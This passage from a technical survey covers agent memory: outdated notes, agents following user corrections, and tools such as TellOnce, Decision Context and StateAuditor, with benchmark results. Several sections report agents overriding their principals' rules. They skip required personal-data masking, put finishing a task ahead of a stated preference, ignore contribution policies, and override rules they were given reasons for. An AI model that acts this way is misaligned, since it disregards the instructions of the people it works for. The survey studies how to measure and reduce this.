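Murshed tested three memory products and ERASE on 150 of the facts. ERASE is a research method that has a model review the five nearest stored notes whenever a new one arrives. Qwen2.5 14B answered the questions in every case.

| System | Current version first | Contamination@5 | Correct answers | Correct answers, short names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain similarity search | 46.0% | 97.3% | 57.3% | 42.7% |
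| Mem0 0.1.118 | 57.3% | 59.3% | 72.0% | 50.0% |
| Mem0 2.0.11 | 48.0% | 94.7% | 62.7% | 58.0% |
| Graphiti, default search | 34.7% | 94.7% | 59.3% | 43.3% |
| Graphiti, search that uses its "invalid" marks | 83.3% | 12.0% | 89.3% | 77.3% |
| LangMem with Qwen2.5 14B | 77.3% | 17.3% | 83.3% | 60.0% |
| LangMem with GLM-4.6 | 14.7% | 75.3% | 61.3% | 41.3% |
| ERASE with GLM-4.6 | 95.3% | 6.0% | 98.0% | 81.3% |

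The older Mem0 release has a model decide whether incoming information updates an existing memory. The newer release saves memories without that step, and its contamination is close to that of plain search. A developer who upgraded could therefore lose the ability to handle corrections without seeing an error message. Murshed recovered most of the loss in both releases, without further model calls, by matching the name in the question and keeping only the newest memory about that subject. Neither release returns the date from which a memory applies, so developers can't simply show that date to the model.

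LangMem did worse with GLM-4.6 because its notes held whole histories with that model, a problem mentioned earlier. ERASE was nearly perfect with full names, but when a new statement used a short name, its search often missed the old note that needed changing. The test used 150 facts and one answering model, so small differences in the table mean little.

### What models do when they see both versions

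In *The Memory Trust Gap*, Hu and Ramachandran (2026) tested how this depends on model size, using four Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. In one scenario, the agent has to book a room. A calendar entry in the prompt gives the current room, and a stored note gives an old one. The table shows how often each model followed the outdated value.

| Situation | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
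| Both values in memory, no calendar entry | 50% | 50% | 1% | 0% |
| Calendar entry and a plain outdated note | 19% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Calendar entry and an outdated note made to look current | 63% | 72% | 93% | 100% |

Larger models were better than smaller ones at ignoring an outdated note, but worse when the note looked recent. To find out why, Hu and Ramachandran varied four features of the note separately. Dating it newer than the calendar entry raised the 8B model's reliance on it by 56 percentage points on average, compared with 26 for the 0.6B model. A one-day difference was enough, and a larger one added little. The larger models read the dates correctly, so their mistake was trusting a wrong date. An official-sounding source raised reliance by only 11 to 14 points, regardless of model size.

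Putting the outdated note first increased the smallest model's reliance on it by 22 points but reduced the 4B and 8B models' reliance by 14 and 11 points. The 4B and 8B results fit Murshed's finding that Qwen2.5 did better when the current version came last.

Adding metadata to the notes helped all four models, but the two larger ones gained more. Resolving the conflict before the models saw the notes brought all four close to perfect accuracy. Hu and Ramachandran tested only small models and gave them fixed text instead of live tools. Much stronger models may be less easily misled, though the trend among these four gives no reason to assume so.

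An outdated note lowers accuracy more than the same amount of irrelevant text. In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) gave two models sets of four numbered statements and told them that higher numbers replace lower ones. Both models answered all 74 questions correctly when the set held the current fact and three unrelated ones. After the researchers swapped one unrelated statement for the outdated version of the fact, accuracy fell to 44.6% for Qwen2.5 7B and 87.8% for Qwen3 14B. All 50 wrong answers gave the outdated value.

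Retrieving more text didn't help either. When Poikarayil and colleagues raised the limit on retrieved text from 64 to 512 tokens, Qwen2.5's accuracy on 100 questions fell from 45% to 32%, even though the results included the current statement every time.

Part of the effect comes from the models' prior knowledge, because the benchmark's corrections are false in the real world. One credits Thomas Kyd with writing *The Marriage of Figaro* and treats the real author, Pierre Beaumarchais, as "outdated". The test therefore can't separate the influence of an old note from that of prior knowledge. For the pnpm correction, both may well favor npm, since it is the more familiar default and a model may already tend to use it.

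### Letting code choose the newest version

If models are unreliable at choosing between versions, ordinary code could choose for them. Reddy and Challaram (2026), in *Reliable Post-Retrieval Assembly for Agent Memory*, tested this on the same benchmark. They originally called the paper "Don't Ask the LLM to Track Freshness". Their method has three steps:

1. Search for the ten best-matching statements.
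2. Have a model list every statement that answers the question, with its number, without choosing among them.
3. Have code return the one with the highest number.

| Method, with GPT-4o-mini | Average over four history lengths | Longest history |
|---|---|---|
| The model answers directly | 67.2% | 61% |
| The model lists candidates, then a model picks the newest | 76.0% | 82% |
| The model lists candidates, then code picks the newest | 78.0% | 82% |

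The original title was somewhat misleading, because most of the gain came from listing the candidates first. Replacing the model with code in the last step added two points on average and nothing on the longest history. GPT-4o-mini could compare two numbers, but it had more trouble when it had to find the relevant statements, ignore its prior knowledge and choose a version in one step. The direct condition also used a different prompt and more random sampling, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of listing.

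Code still has the practical advantages of applying the same rule every time and letting a developer log which note it chose and why. But the rule has to suit the question. On 45 questions about updated facts in realistic chat histories, the method got 26 right and direct answering got 29, a difference that could easily be due to chance. One question that only direct answering got right was about the previous value, and code that always returns the newest value will get such questions wrong.

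Reddy and Challaram resolve the conflict again at every question. *MoM* (2026) compares this approach with resolving it once and storing the result. In its test cases, two reports place an object in different locations, with no indication of which is right, until a later check settles it. Over 140 cases, accuracy after the check was 97.9% when the system recorded the outcome and 57.1% when a model reread the raw reports for each question. A user's correction works much like the check, which is a reason to record it as a decision about the old note rather than just another note.

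The newest statement can also be wrong, especially when several agents write to the same memory. *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) describes fixed code that can leave a conflict undecided. Compared with always keeping the latest write, this code cut the rate of wrong overwrites by 67.8% on one benchmark and 45.3% on another, but it decided fewer cases.

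### A stored rule that the agent rarely saw

Choosing between versions matters only if the right note reaches the model. In an experiment reported in *Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026), an agent had the right rule in memory on 154 occasions, but the software showed it to the model on only 40 of them. Lorica (2026) discusses this case in *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep*, alongside findings from Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026).

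In the benchmark, agents solve puzzles in which a hidden rule turns one colored grid into another. Each of 25 puzzles appears eight times with new grids. The agent can request worked examples, but every example and every wrong answer uses up part of a fixed budget. Failing a puzzle uses up the whole budget. Each appearance starts a new conversation, so only stored notes carry over.

GLM-5.3 Flash, running in software called prime-agent, saved 106 notes and wrote down a rule for every puzzle. But prime-agent listed at most six notes at the start of each conversation, and it picked them before the puzzle appeared.

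| When a puzzle with a stored rule returned | Cases | Examples bought | Budget used | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The list included its rule | 40 | 0.88 | 10.6% | 40 |
| The list did not include its rule | 114 | 2.11 | 23.7% | 108 |

Without any memory, the agent used 24.7% of the budget on returning puzzles, so a rule missing from the list was almost no help. The agent could have searched its notes, but it searched or read them on only 43 of the 154 occasions. The list was not a random sample of the rules, so some of the difference could reflect which puzzles happened to be on it. The design is still clearly flawed, because no ranking method can pick the right six notes before the task is known.

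Lenton and colleagues also tested putting every memory in the prompt, so that none had to be selected. Qwen3.5-9B used notes and programs that GLM-5.3 Flash had written while solving the same puzzles. With six notes listed and instructions to look in a folder for the rest, Qwen used 34% less of its budget on familiar puzzles than it did without memory. With all 71 files in every prompt, about 89,000 tokens, it used 64% less. Including everything is reasonable for a small store of tested programs, but it would work less well for personal memories, given how often models in PersistBench applied irrelevant ones. Lorica recommends a small index that points to detailed records, which works only if the agent follows the pointers.

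Ranking also can't help when the only note on a subject is wrong. Lorica describes an experiment in which an agent kept going the wrong way because its note about a location was incorrect, until an offline review caught the error. Anthropic calls such reviews "dreaming". They can correct notes that no user has complained about, but the agent keeps making the mistake until the next review.

### When reranking is enough

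Reranking can be enough when each fact has only one or two versions, the dates are trustworthy, and a capable model sees the dates with the notes. It also keeps the history available for questions about the past. If a program uses only the first result, contamination doesn't matter, and StaleBench's 92.5% is the relevant figure. An error rate of a few percent may be acceptable for restaurant suggestions, but not for commands that change a production system.

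The system should keep the old note out of search results when dates are missing or change each time the agent rewrites a summary, when a fact has changed several times, or when a small model reads the results. It can mark the old note as outdated, provided the search skips marked notes, or filter the results to keep only the newest note on each subject. Both methods depend on recognizing which notes concern the same fact, so they need testing with the short, vague wording that users type.

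Retiring the March note takes one edit, so there is little reason to rely on ranking for the pnpm correction. Reranking and visible dates are more useful for protecting against npm notes that nobody has found yet.

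## Getting the agent to follow a correction it has retrieved

The agent may still run npm even when the pnpm correction is in its context and the store contains no old npm note. The main remedies for this access–compliance gap are to give the agent the rule just before the step it governs and to check the agent's work afterward.

### How large the gap is

To measure the gap, Zhou and colleagues, who built TellOnce, collected 32 long transcripts of one person's work with coding agents over about two months. They found 142 cases where an agent's behavior conflicted with a correction. They turned 19 of these cases into new tasks with 29 checks, such as whether the agent had deleted its temporary files. They used the other 123 to build the rules and memories. Six models then attempted the tasks under five conditions.

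| What the agent had | Checks passed, average of six models |
|---|---|
| No rules | 31.6% |
| Up to five memories retrieved by Mem0 | 42.5% |
| All 29 rules in context | 55.0% |
| Only the rules relevant to the task | 54.0% |
| The relevant rules with explicit conditions, plus checks on the agent's work | 70.1% |

Without any rules, the agents did nearly a third of what the user wanted. Putting every rule in context added 23 points, which is roughly how much access to the rules helped. Mem0 added only 11 points, but its failures could come from the search, the wording of the memories or the agent's response to them. Narrowing the list to the relevant rules made no real difference, so distraction by irrelevant rules doesn't explain why the agents still failed almost half of the checks.

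The last two rows give the most informative comparison because the agents had the same relevant preferences in both. Adding explicit conditions and checks raised compliance by 16 points. In one example, the user complained that the agent had left debug files behind again. Mem0 stored this as a preference for cleaning up such files, which was accurate but gave no way to test whether the agent had done so. The compiled rule required a checker to look for temporary or debug files in the final workspace. Because the wording and the checking changed together, the diagnostic can't separate their effects.

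The test is also small. Sixteen points is about five of the 29 checks per model, and using six models doesn't help much because they all face the same checks. Zhou and colleagues picked the tasks by hand and kept only complaints that had recurred, so these preferences may be unusually hard for agents to follow. The percentages therefore don't estimate how often a typical user's corrections fail.

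Evidence from many more projects suggests that the gap isn't limited to one user. Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, compared agents' code changes in 268 real repositories with the instructions in files such as AGENTS.md, which coding agents load at the start of a session. Agents followed the instructions more often than not. They tended to follow a given instruction either consistently or never, though small counts probably explain part of this split. The median instruction applied to only three changes, and about a quarter applied to just one, so their compliance rate could only be 0% or 100%.

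### Which rules agents ignore

Compliance depends a lot on what the rule requires. *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (2026) tested four coding agents on open-source projects' rules for contributions made with AI. The agents opened the policy file in only 12 of 347 runs, and nearly all violations began with this failure to read the rules. The experimenters then quoted the rule directly to the agents. Compliance with a rule to disclose the use of AI rose to 77% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 76% for GPT-5.5. When the rule required the agent to refuse the task, GPT-5.5 complied 10% of the time and the other three agents never did.

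*The Compliance Gap* (2026) found a similar split in how agents followed procedures. In one task, agents gave the required reasons for their decisions in 97% of sessions, but in another they skipped the required masking of personal data in 96%. The paper suggests this is because training on human preferences rewards detailed, helpful answers but not carrying out steps in the right order. The data fit this explanation but don't rule out others.

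The pnpm correction should be one of the easier rules to follow, because using pnpm doesn't stop the agent from finishing the task. "Ask me before you deploy" is harder, because the agent has to stop just when it could finish. In the TellOnce diagnostic, agents sometimes recognized a preference but treated it as less important than completing the task.

### TellOnce: turning a correction into a check

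TellOnce runs alongside an agent and leaves its model unchanged. It handles a correction in six steps:

1. A language model looks for a possible correction in each user message, then reads the recent conversation to work out what the user meant. Every rule it proposes must rest on the user's own words.
2. The system sets the rule's scope. "For this refactor only, add no dependencies" is temporary, so it stores nothing. The same request for "this project" becomes a project rule, which the system compares with existing rules and may use to revise one of them.
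3. It compiles a check, which specifies when the rule applies, what evidence to examine and what counts as a violation. A small program can check a word limit, but most rules need a language model as judge.
4. It validates the check on three to nine invented examples. A separate model call labels the examples without seeing the intended answers. The check becomes active only if those labels agree with the intended ones and the check gets every example right.
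5. In later tasks, it selects the relevant rules and shows them to the agent. It can run checks before an action, after the agent writes a file, and before a reply reaches the user.
6. If it finds a violation, it can block the action or ask the agent for a revision, up to three times per user message in the main experiments. The agent can appeal by supplying evidence.

A check before an action could block `npm install`. But TellOnce writes program checks only for rules that apply everywhere without exceptions, so a rule for one repository would need a model call, even though a one-line script could enforce it.

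#### Results on new tasks

Zhou and colleagues tested the whole system on ClawArena, in which an agent answers questions and edits files while the files keep changing, and on travel-planning tasks from MemoryArena. Three simulated users with different preferences corrected the agents during learning tasks. The researchers then froze what each system had learned and gave the agents new tasks without further corrections. The table shows the share of questions on which the agent violated at least one preference. PGMem was the best of the competing memory systems.

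| Test and model | No memory | Mem0 | PGMem | TellOnce's relevant rules as text, no checks | Full TellOnce |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClawArena, GPT-5.6 Luna | 99.8% | 83.1% | 73.6% | 49.8% | 34.7% |
| ClawArena, GPT-5.6 Sol | 100.0% | 93.0% | 81.5% | 55.5% | 39.2% |
| ClawArena, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.8% | 96.1% | 88.1% | 84.7% | 68.8% |
| MemoryArena, GPT-5.6 Luna | 56.5% | 53.6% | 36.5% | 14.3% | 13.6% |
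| MemoryArena, GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.2% | 47.5% | 15.6% | 14.1% | 12.6% |
| MemoryArena, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.8% | 33.8% | 32.7% | 17.2% | 14.5% |

Much of the improvement came from the rules. In four of the six settings, replacing PGMem's memories with TellOnce's rules reduced violations more than adding the checks did. The checks helped most on ClawArena, where they reduced violations by another 15 to 16 points for each model. Task scores stayed within about 1.6 points of the best competing method's, so following the rules didn't make the agents much worse at their tasks.

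Violation rates on ClawArena were still above a third for every model, and above two thirds for Haiku. The measure is strict, since a question counts as violated if the agent breaks even one preference. If five preferences applied to each question and the agent followed each one 92% of the time, independently, about 34% of questions would contain a violation. This is still a reasonable measure of the user's experience, because any violation could mean having to correct the agent again.

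The results may be biased because one model, GPT-6 Luna, played the simulated users, ran TellOnce's checks and scored the violations. A checker that shares the scorer's judgment has an advantage over systems without a checker, and real users might judge the same outputs differently. In a separate comparison with five real researchers, the simulated user was good at deciding when to object but captured the researcher's preference in only 66.8% of cases. Zhou and colleagues also didn't give the competing systems the same amount of computation.

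The installable plugins also differ from the experimental system. In Claude Code, the plugin runs its checks when the agent is about to finish. If a model judges that the agent broke a rule, the plugin issues a warning for a later turn but doesn't hold back the current reply. People who install it shouldn't expect the violation rates in the table.

### Decision Context: delivering the rule when it applies

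Vahdat and Vaezipoor's system, Decision Context, is designed to prevent the violation by giving the agent the rule just before the relevant decision. Some evidence suggests that an instruction given at the start of a session loses its effect. In *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026), agents tended to follow even a trivial instruction less often as they wrote more code. The length of the instruction file and conflicts between files made no measurable difference within the ranges tested.

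Decision Context rewrites each correction as a short directive and identifies the point in the session when knowing the rule would have prevented the mistake. It adds formatting rules at the start of later sessions, since they apply to any topic. For other rules, the system searches again after each tool call, using everything the agent has done so far, and adds any newly relevant rule before the next step. For example, it would add a rule about suspended accounts after a lookup showed that the customer's account was suspended.

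Vahdat and Vaezipoor tested it on DC-Bench, their set of 71 scenarios in financial analysis and customer support. The corrections come from real agent sessions, but the tools are simulated and return fixed results. A model judge scores each output against a weighted list of requirements, and an output that breaks certain fixed constraints, such as a limit on tool calls, scores zero. Average compliance was 10% without memory, 55% with naive retrieval, which pastes in matching pieces of old sessions, and 95% with the full system. The full system added 159 tokens to the agent's context per query, compared with 1,705 for naive retrieval.

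Timing was one of several changes behind this 40-point gain. Vahdat and Vaezipoor built three intermediate versions, which scored 63%, 70% and 82%. The last step, from 82% to 95%, introduced timed delivery together with compiled corrections and a way to resolve conflicts between users. On the 12 scenarios where a rule applied only under a certain condition, which are probably the best test of timing, that step raised compliance from 84% to 95%.

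The wording of a rule also seems to matter, since agents followed directives more consistently than descriptions of past corrections. Adding a one-sentence reason to each directive left the score flat or slightly lower on every model tested. Vahdat and Vaezipoor think that a model given a reason evaluates it and sometimes overrides the rule.

Another experiment kept the original conversation, including the corrections, in the agent's context. Compliance across 54 scenarios was 69% with the conversation alone and 90% when Decision Context added its rules. Part of the difference comes from scenarios about lessons from failed tool calls, which no user had stated. Still, the result suggests that an agent can benefit from a well-timed rule even before the session ends.

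Memory can also make an agent worse. In one scenario, the agent was supposed to avoid carrying a rule over to a new case. It scored 100% without memory, 40% with naive retrieval, 0% with each of the three intermediate versions, and 100% with the full system.

#### Why 95% and 70% can't be ranked

Both systems turn a correction into a short rule with a defined scope. Decision Context focuses on when the agent sees the rule, and it doesn't inspect the result. TellOnce normally shows the agent the rules at the start of a user's turn, then inspects what the agent does with them. Combining the two approaches seems promising, but neither team tested this.

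Decision Context's 95% and the 70.1% that TellOnce reached in its diagnostic come from different tests, so they don't show which system is better. DC-Bench gives partial credit and starts every scenario with an empty memory, so rules from one scenario can't interfere with another. The diagnostic used one person's recurring complaints and scored each check as passed or failed, while on ClawArena a single violation fails the whole answer. Without memory, compliance was 10% on DC-Bench and 31.6% in the diagnostic. The models also differed, and each team tested its own system on preferences it had chosen or written. Ranking the systems would require running both on the same tasks with the same model.

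### STALE: knowing that a fact has changed and acting on it

A directive such as "use pnpm" states the new behavior. A corrected fact often doesn't, so the agent has to work out what follows from it. *STALE* tests this with 400 scenarios, each containing 50 sessions of conversation, or about 150,000 tokens. Somewhere in the history, a new remark makes an earlier one outdated without explicitly contradicting it. For example, a user who cycles to work later mentions a broken leg. Three probes follow:

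- The recognition probe asks directly whether the old fact still holds: does the user still commute by bike?
- The premise probe assumes that it does, by requesting a maintenance plan for the bike that the user rides every day.
- The adaptation probe asks for help with something that depends on the new fact, such as planning this week's commute, without mentioning either remark.

The table covers the scenarios in which both remarks concern the same fact, such as where the user lives. LightMem and CUPMem are memory systems that both ran on GPT-4o-mini.

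| System | Recognizes the change | Rejects the outdated premise | Adapts an open-ended plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B, full history | 76.0% | 4.0% | 39.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, full history | 92.0% | 30.0% | 71.0% |
| LightMem | 52.5% | 1.0% | 23.5% |
| CUPMem | 91.0% | 78.0% | 32.0% |

*STALE* presents CUPMem, a prototype built in response to these failures. When a new session arrives, CUPMem searches for stored facts that the session makes outdated, including facts in related areas of the user's life. When a question comes in, it gives the model only the facts it still classes as valid. This made it far better than the other systems at rejecting outdated premises, but it adapted its plans in only 32% of cases.

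The judge failed the remaining 68% of plans, some because they were based on the old fact and others because they were too vague to show any awareness of the new one. In a check against human ratings of two other models, the judge rejected 7 of the 42 adapted answers that people had accepted. If it wrongly rejected the same share of CUPMem's adapted plans, the true pass rate would be about 38%.

The figure also comes from an old model. In *TRACE*, Xiong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran CUPMem with a newer Qwen model on a small subset of *STALE*, and it adapted its plans 75% of the time. The subset contained only indirect changes, like the broken leg, and CUPMem originally scored 43% on changes of that kind. They also recast the scenarios as an agent returning to a team, so the two scores aren't strictly comparable. The newer run used a lot of tokens, about two million per scenario.

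The changes in *STALE* are implicit. A user who writes "I've moved to Austin, so stop suggesting things in Seattle" gives a much clearer signal, so an agent should handle that correction better than these scores suggest. But once the conversation is over and the new fact is one memory among many, the agent faces much the same problem.

#### Moving from Seattle to Austin

In one scenario from *STALE*, a user who has lived in Seattle for several years mentions settling into a new place in Austin and setting up utilities there. LightMem stored the Austin remarks but also kept the Seattle memory active. When asked whether the user still lived in Seattle, it correctly answered that the user had moved to Austin.

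The system then received a request for neighborhood resources that assumed the user still lived in Seattle. The Seattle memory ranked first in the search and the best Austin memory ranked tenth, and the answer began with advice about Seattle. The system accepted the false assumption even though it had just used the correct information to answer a direct question.

The open-ended probe failed too, but better compliance couldn't have fixed it, because none of the 20 memories that the search returned mentioned Austin. Across all the open-ended probes, though, LightMem retrieved the new information 67.8% of the time and still failed in 78.6% of those cases.

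### StateAuditor: checking a draft against what has changed

An agent can check each draft answer against memory before sending it. The usual method extracts the draft's claims and looks for evidence against them, but Sun and He (2026), in *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not*, found that it misses many of the failures. Suppose the user from the last example asks for weekend ideas and the draft suggests the ferry to Bainbridge Island. The suggestion assumes that the user lives near Seattle, but the draft never states this, so the check finds nothing to contradict. With GPT-5.5 as the checker, the method found the outdated assumption in 88% of answers to direct questions and every answer to a question with a false premise, but in only 38% of open-ended answers.

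Their system, StateAuditor, adds a check in the opposite direction:

1. It lists the facts about the user that have changed, with the old and current values. Here, the user's home has changed from Seattle to Austin.
2. For each one, a model judges whether the draft fits the current value. A Bainbridge ferry trip does not fit life in Austin.
3. Ordinary code confirms that the quoted memories exist and that the new one has the later date.
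4. A model rewrites the draft for Austin and may briefly acknowledge the move. If the memories don't settle which value is current, the system answers and asks the user to confirm.

Sun and He tested StateAuditor on all 400 *STALE* scenarios, with Claude Sonnet 5 writing the drafts.

| System | All three probes | Adapts plan after a direct change | Adapts plan after an indirect change |
|---|---|---|---|
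| Drafts without a check | 39.5% | 63.5% | 49.0% |
| Earlier version of StateAuditor | 68.6% | 72.5% | 60.0% |
| StateAuditor | 73.6% | 80.5% | 75.5% |

The newer version scores 5 points higher (95% interval 2.9 to 7.2) than the earlier version, which already checked drafts in both directions, and 34 points higher than unchecked drafts. It adds explicit pairs of old and new values, with dated evidence for each value. Extra computation doesn't explain the 5-point gain, because a control with the same evidence and number of model calls but no such pairs improved by only 0.6 points. Removing step 3 left the score essentially unchanged, since the model rarely proposed a change with bad evidence. The code may be more useful with weaker models, and it leaves a record that a developer can inspect.

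The gain was uneven, and recognition of indirect changes fell from 67.5% to 63.0%. On 120 harder scenarios written by Claude, StateAuditor rewrote drafts but didn't improve accuracy (53.3% and 54.2%, a difference that chance could explain). On a benchmark of changing preferences, it raised accuracy from 30.8% to 45.8%, but most of that improvement came from checking drafts at all, since a control that checked them without pairing old and new values reached 41.7%.

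### What checking costs

StateAuditor needs six model calls, which cost about $0.34 per scenario and add roughly five seconds to a reply. That delay is acceptable for a travel plan but annoying in quick conversation. Running several model calls before each action would be impractical for a coding agent that takes hundreds of small actions. Decision Context's overhead is mostly up front. It used about 25,000 tokens to process the corrections in a scenario, and saved that many after about four queries because its later prompts were shorter than those of naive retrieval.

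**False alarms** can be a bigger problem than the calls. On examples without outdated information, the full StateAuditor rewrote 80% of the replies, mostly to ask the user to confirm something. Depending on the judge model, 56–94% of these questions were unnecessary. When Sun and He allowed only repairs and no questions, the rewrite rate fell to 3% and the *STALE* score dropped only from 73.6% to 72.3%, which is a good trade for most assistants. The checks can also damage correct answers. On 72 ordinary memory questions, the earlier version lowered accuracy from 86.1% to 72.2%.

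TellOnce's model-based checker misjudged 3 of 48 outputs in a separate test. If a checker wrongly flags 4% of compliant outputs, a task with ten independent checks has about a one-in-three chance of a false alarm. The agent may then change an output that was already right, which is one reason to let it appeal the flag.

**Some rules can't be checked** from the evidence available. Zhou and colleagues examined 31 clearly specified rules and found 19 like this. TellOnce correctly declined to write checks for those 19 and produced fully validated checks for 8 of the other 12, so only about a quarter of the 31 rules ended up with one. Collecting better evidence sometimes helps. Voria and colleagues give the example of the rule "run the linter". A linter is a program that looks for style problems and likely bugs, and running it leaves no trace in the finished code. A log of the agent's commands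 would show whether the agent had run it.

Rules about manner or judgment are harder to check, and agents may also follow them less. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) examined a chatbot that guided people through reflection exercises. The chatbot's instructions told it to keep replies to two sentences and to ask gently challenging questions. It kept to the limit in 72% of its replies but challenged users in only 1.2% of cases. If this pattern is general, automatic checks will be hardest to apply to the corrections that agents are least likely to follow.

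Rewording a correction so that violations can be counted may help even without a checker. An earlier version of the same chatbot was told to avoid long responses and averaged 3.8 sentences per turn, compared with 2.3 under the two-sentence limit. The two versions also differed in other ways, but a user who wants shorter answers loses little by giving a number. No number captures what a user wants from a correction such as "be more tactful", and training that behavior into the model's weights may be a better option.

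A check also can't help if the system never selects the rule. As TellOnce's library grew from 47 to 497 rules, the share of relevant rules it selected fell from 93% to 80%. For a rule as simple as the pnpm correction, it is safer not to depend on selection. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* recommends enforcing important rules with ordinary tools, such as automated tests that run on every code change. A script that rejects npm's version record in this repository would need no model call and would work whether or not the agent remembered the correction.

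## Training corrections into the model's weights

An operator can train a correction such as "be more tactful" into a model only if the operator controls the weights, as a company does when it runs an open-weight model on its own machines. When a shared model is trained on many users' reactions, no single correction determines the result.

For one agent or user, the operator can train a new adapter for each lesson and load it when the lesson applies, keep fine-tuning one adapter as corrections arrive, or edit a single fact in the model's original weights.

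| | New adapter per lesson | One adapter, trained repeatedly | Direct editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the correction becomes | Up to 24 examples of better behavior | Accepted attempts, and pairs of a bad attempt and a better retry | A subject, a relation and a new value |
| Time | About 8 minutes, including 1.5 minutes of training | 1–4 minutes of training per night | Usually seconds to minutes per fact |
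| What else may change | Any task for which the system loads the adapter by mistake | Everything the agent does, including what it learned earlier | Unrelated facts, reasoning and earlier edits |
| How to undo it | Delete the adapter | Return to an earlier version and lose what came after | Restore the old weights or edit again |

*Don't Forget What You Just Learned* reports the times for separate adapters, and *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) reports those for nightly training. The speeds aren't comparable because the adapters were for a 27-billion-parameter model, while the nightly training used much smaller models.

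### Turning a remark into training examples

Training needs examples of what to do, and a correction like "we're on pnpm here", given after an agent runs npm, isn't one. A common solution is to convert each user reaction into a score and reinforce the outputs that score well. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback without Scalar Rewards*, point out that this discards much of the feedback. "Redundant but correct" and "compact but full of typos" might both become 0.8, and a model can't tell from that score alone whether to cut words or fix spelling. Likewise, a model can't learn from a low score for running npm that it should have used pnpm.

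Luo and colleagues train on the words instead. Each example shows the model an instruction together with the comment that a response received, and the model learns to produce that response. It ends up approximating

π(o | x, c) ∝ π₀(o | x) · p(c | x, o),

which is the original probability of response o to instruction x, reweighted by how likely that response is to draw comment c. The operator then puts a favorable comment in the prompt to get responses that would earn it. In pilot experiments, this matched or beat strong methods based on scores. But general praise in the prompt wouldn't tell the agent which package manager a repository uses, so the method suits corrections about quality better than corrections about particular facts.

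A model can often follow a correction while it is in context, and two other approaches make use of this. In one, the model writes its own training examples of the corrected behavior. The other trains an adapter to make the model behave without the correction as it does with the correction in context.

### A separate adapter for each lesson

Self-Direction, the system in *Don't Forget What You Just Learned*, has the model write its own examples. When an agent fails a task, it proceeds as follows:

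1. The same model reviews the failed attempt and writes up to 24 short examples, each with an instruction and a better response. The system needs at least eight valid ones.
2. The system trains a rank-16 LoRA on them. It derives the matrix A from the model's existing weights and freezes it, so that only B changes. B contains at most about 0.02% as many numbers as the base model.
3. The agent retries the task with the adapter loaded. If it fails again, the system unloads the adapter and the original model makes a final attempt.
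4. The system stores the adapter with a description of the task. After a later failure on a similar task, a router can load this adapter instead of training a new one.

In the experiments, the model was told only which of a few broad kinds of failure had occurred, such as a wrong answer or too many steps, and was never given the right answer. A user's correction would usually contain more information, but the experiments didn't test such corrections.

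Training took 81 seconds on average on an Nvidia H200, a data-center processor. Writing the examples took another 6.8 minutes, bringing the total to 8.2 minutes. An adapter could therefore take effect on the same day as the correction, though the agent would still need the correction in its context for the next few commands.

| Tasks, with Qwen3.6-27B | Original agent | Full Self-Direction procedure |
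|---|---|---|
| GAIA (research questions) | 38.8% | 55.8% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 51.7% | 65.5% |
| Claw-Eval (tasks with simulated email, calendars and business software) | 64.4% | 73.3% |

On Claw-Eval, the share of tasks that the agent solved in all three runs rose from 51.6% to 64.6%. This doesn't measure persistence, because each run repeated the whole learning process independently. The procedure also allowed up to three attempts per task in each run, while the original agent had one. Retrying alone would have done about as well in a single run, since the original agent solved 73.9% of the tasks in at least one of three attempts. On GAIA, the procedure did better than retrying, since the original agent solved only about 50% of the tasks in three attempts.

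In a fairer test, Self-Direction and plain retrying each faced 185 earlier mistakes three times, with up to two attempts each time. Self-Direction solved 35 of the 185 at every encounter, compared with 18 for plain retrying. Most of the difference came from GAIA, where the counts were 20 and 7 of 101. On the other two benchmarks combined, they were 15 and 11 of 84. So the repairs weren't all luck, but about four in five of the mistakes still came back at least once with Self-Direction.

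#### Why the wrong adapter does harm

The full procedure recovered 27.7% of the GAIA tasks that the agent had initially failed. When the experimenters deliberately loaded the least similar adapter in the library, recovery fell to 9.6%, lower than retrying with no adapter. A single adapter trained on the lessons from all the failures recovered 14.6% or 16.7%, depending on its size. A plain text file of lessons did slightly better, at 18.1%. Seven of the full procedure's 28 recoveries came from the final attempt, which used no adapter, so the adapters account for recovering roughly 21% of the failed tasks, not far above the text file.

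While an adapter is loaded, it changes how the model computes every word, even when the correction it was trained on doesn't apply. An irrelevant note in context, by contrast, may do no harm because the model can ignore it.

The system therefore has to pick the right adapter for each task, which is the retrieval problem again. Self-Direction's router compares embeddings of task descriptions, so it can miss the pnpm adapter when the user asks for a date picker, just as a search can miss the pnpm note. This mistake is harder to diagnose than a bad search result because nobody can read an adapter to see what it changes in the model's behavior.

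The router can require a minimum similarity before it loads an adapter. With adapters from all three benchmarks in one library, a threshold of 0.55 prevented every match between a task and another benchmark's adapter, and accuracy held up until the threshold fell below about 0.30. But research questions and command-line tasks are easy to tell apart. Identical requests from the same user in an npm repository and a pnpm repository would be harder to separate. *HoReN* (2026), which stores edits outside the model's original weights, describes how routing gets harder as edits accumulate, because the routing rule must distinguish between memories that lie closer and closer together.

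Self-Direction limits the danger by giving every task to the original model first and consulting the library only after a failure, which protects tasks that already work. But the agent then repeats a corrected mistake before the adapter loads. It would run npm, and would retry with pnpm only after someone or something noticed the mistake. Loading the adapter from the start would prevent the mistake but give up the protection. For a rule about one repository, the operator could skip the similarity search and load the adapter whenever the agent opens that repository.

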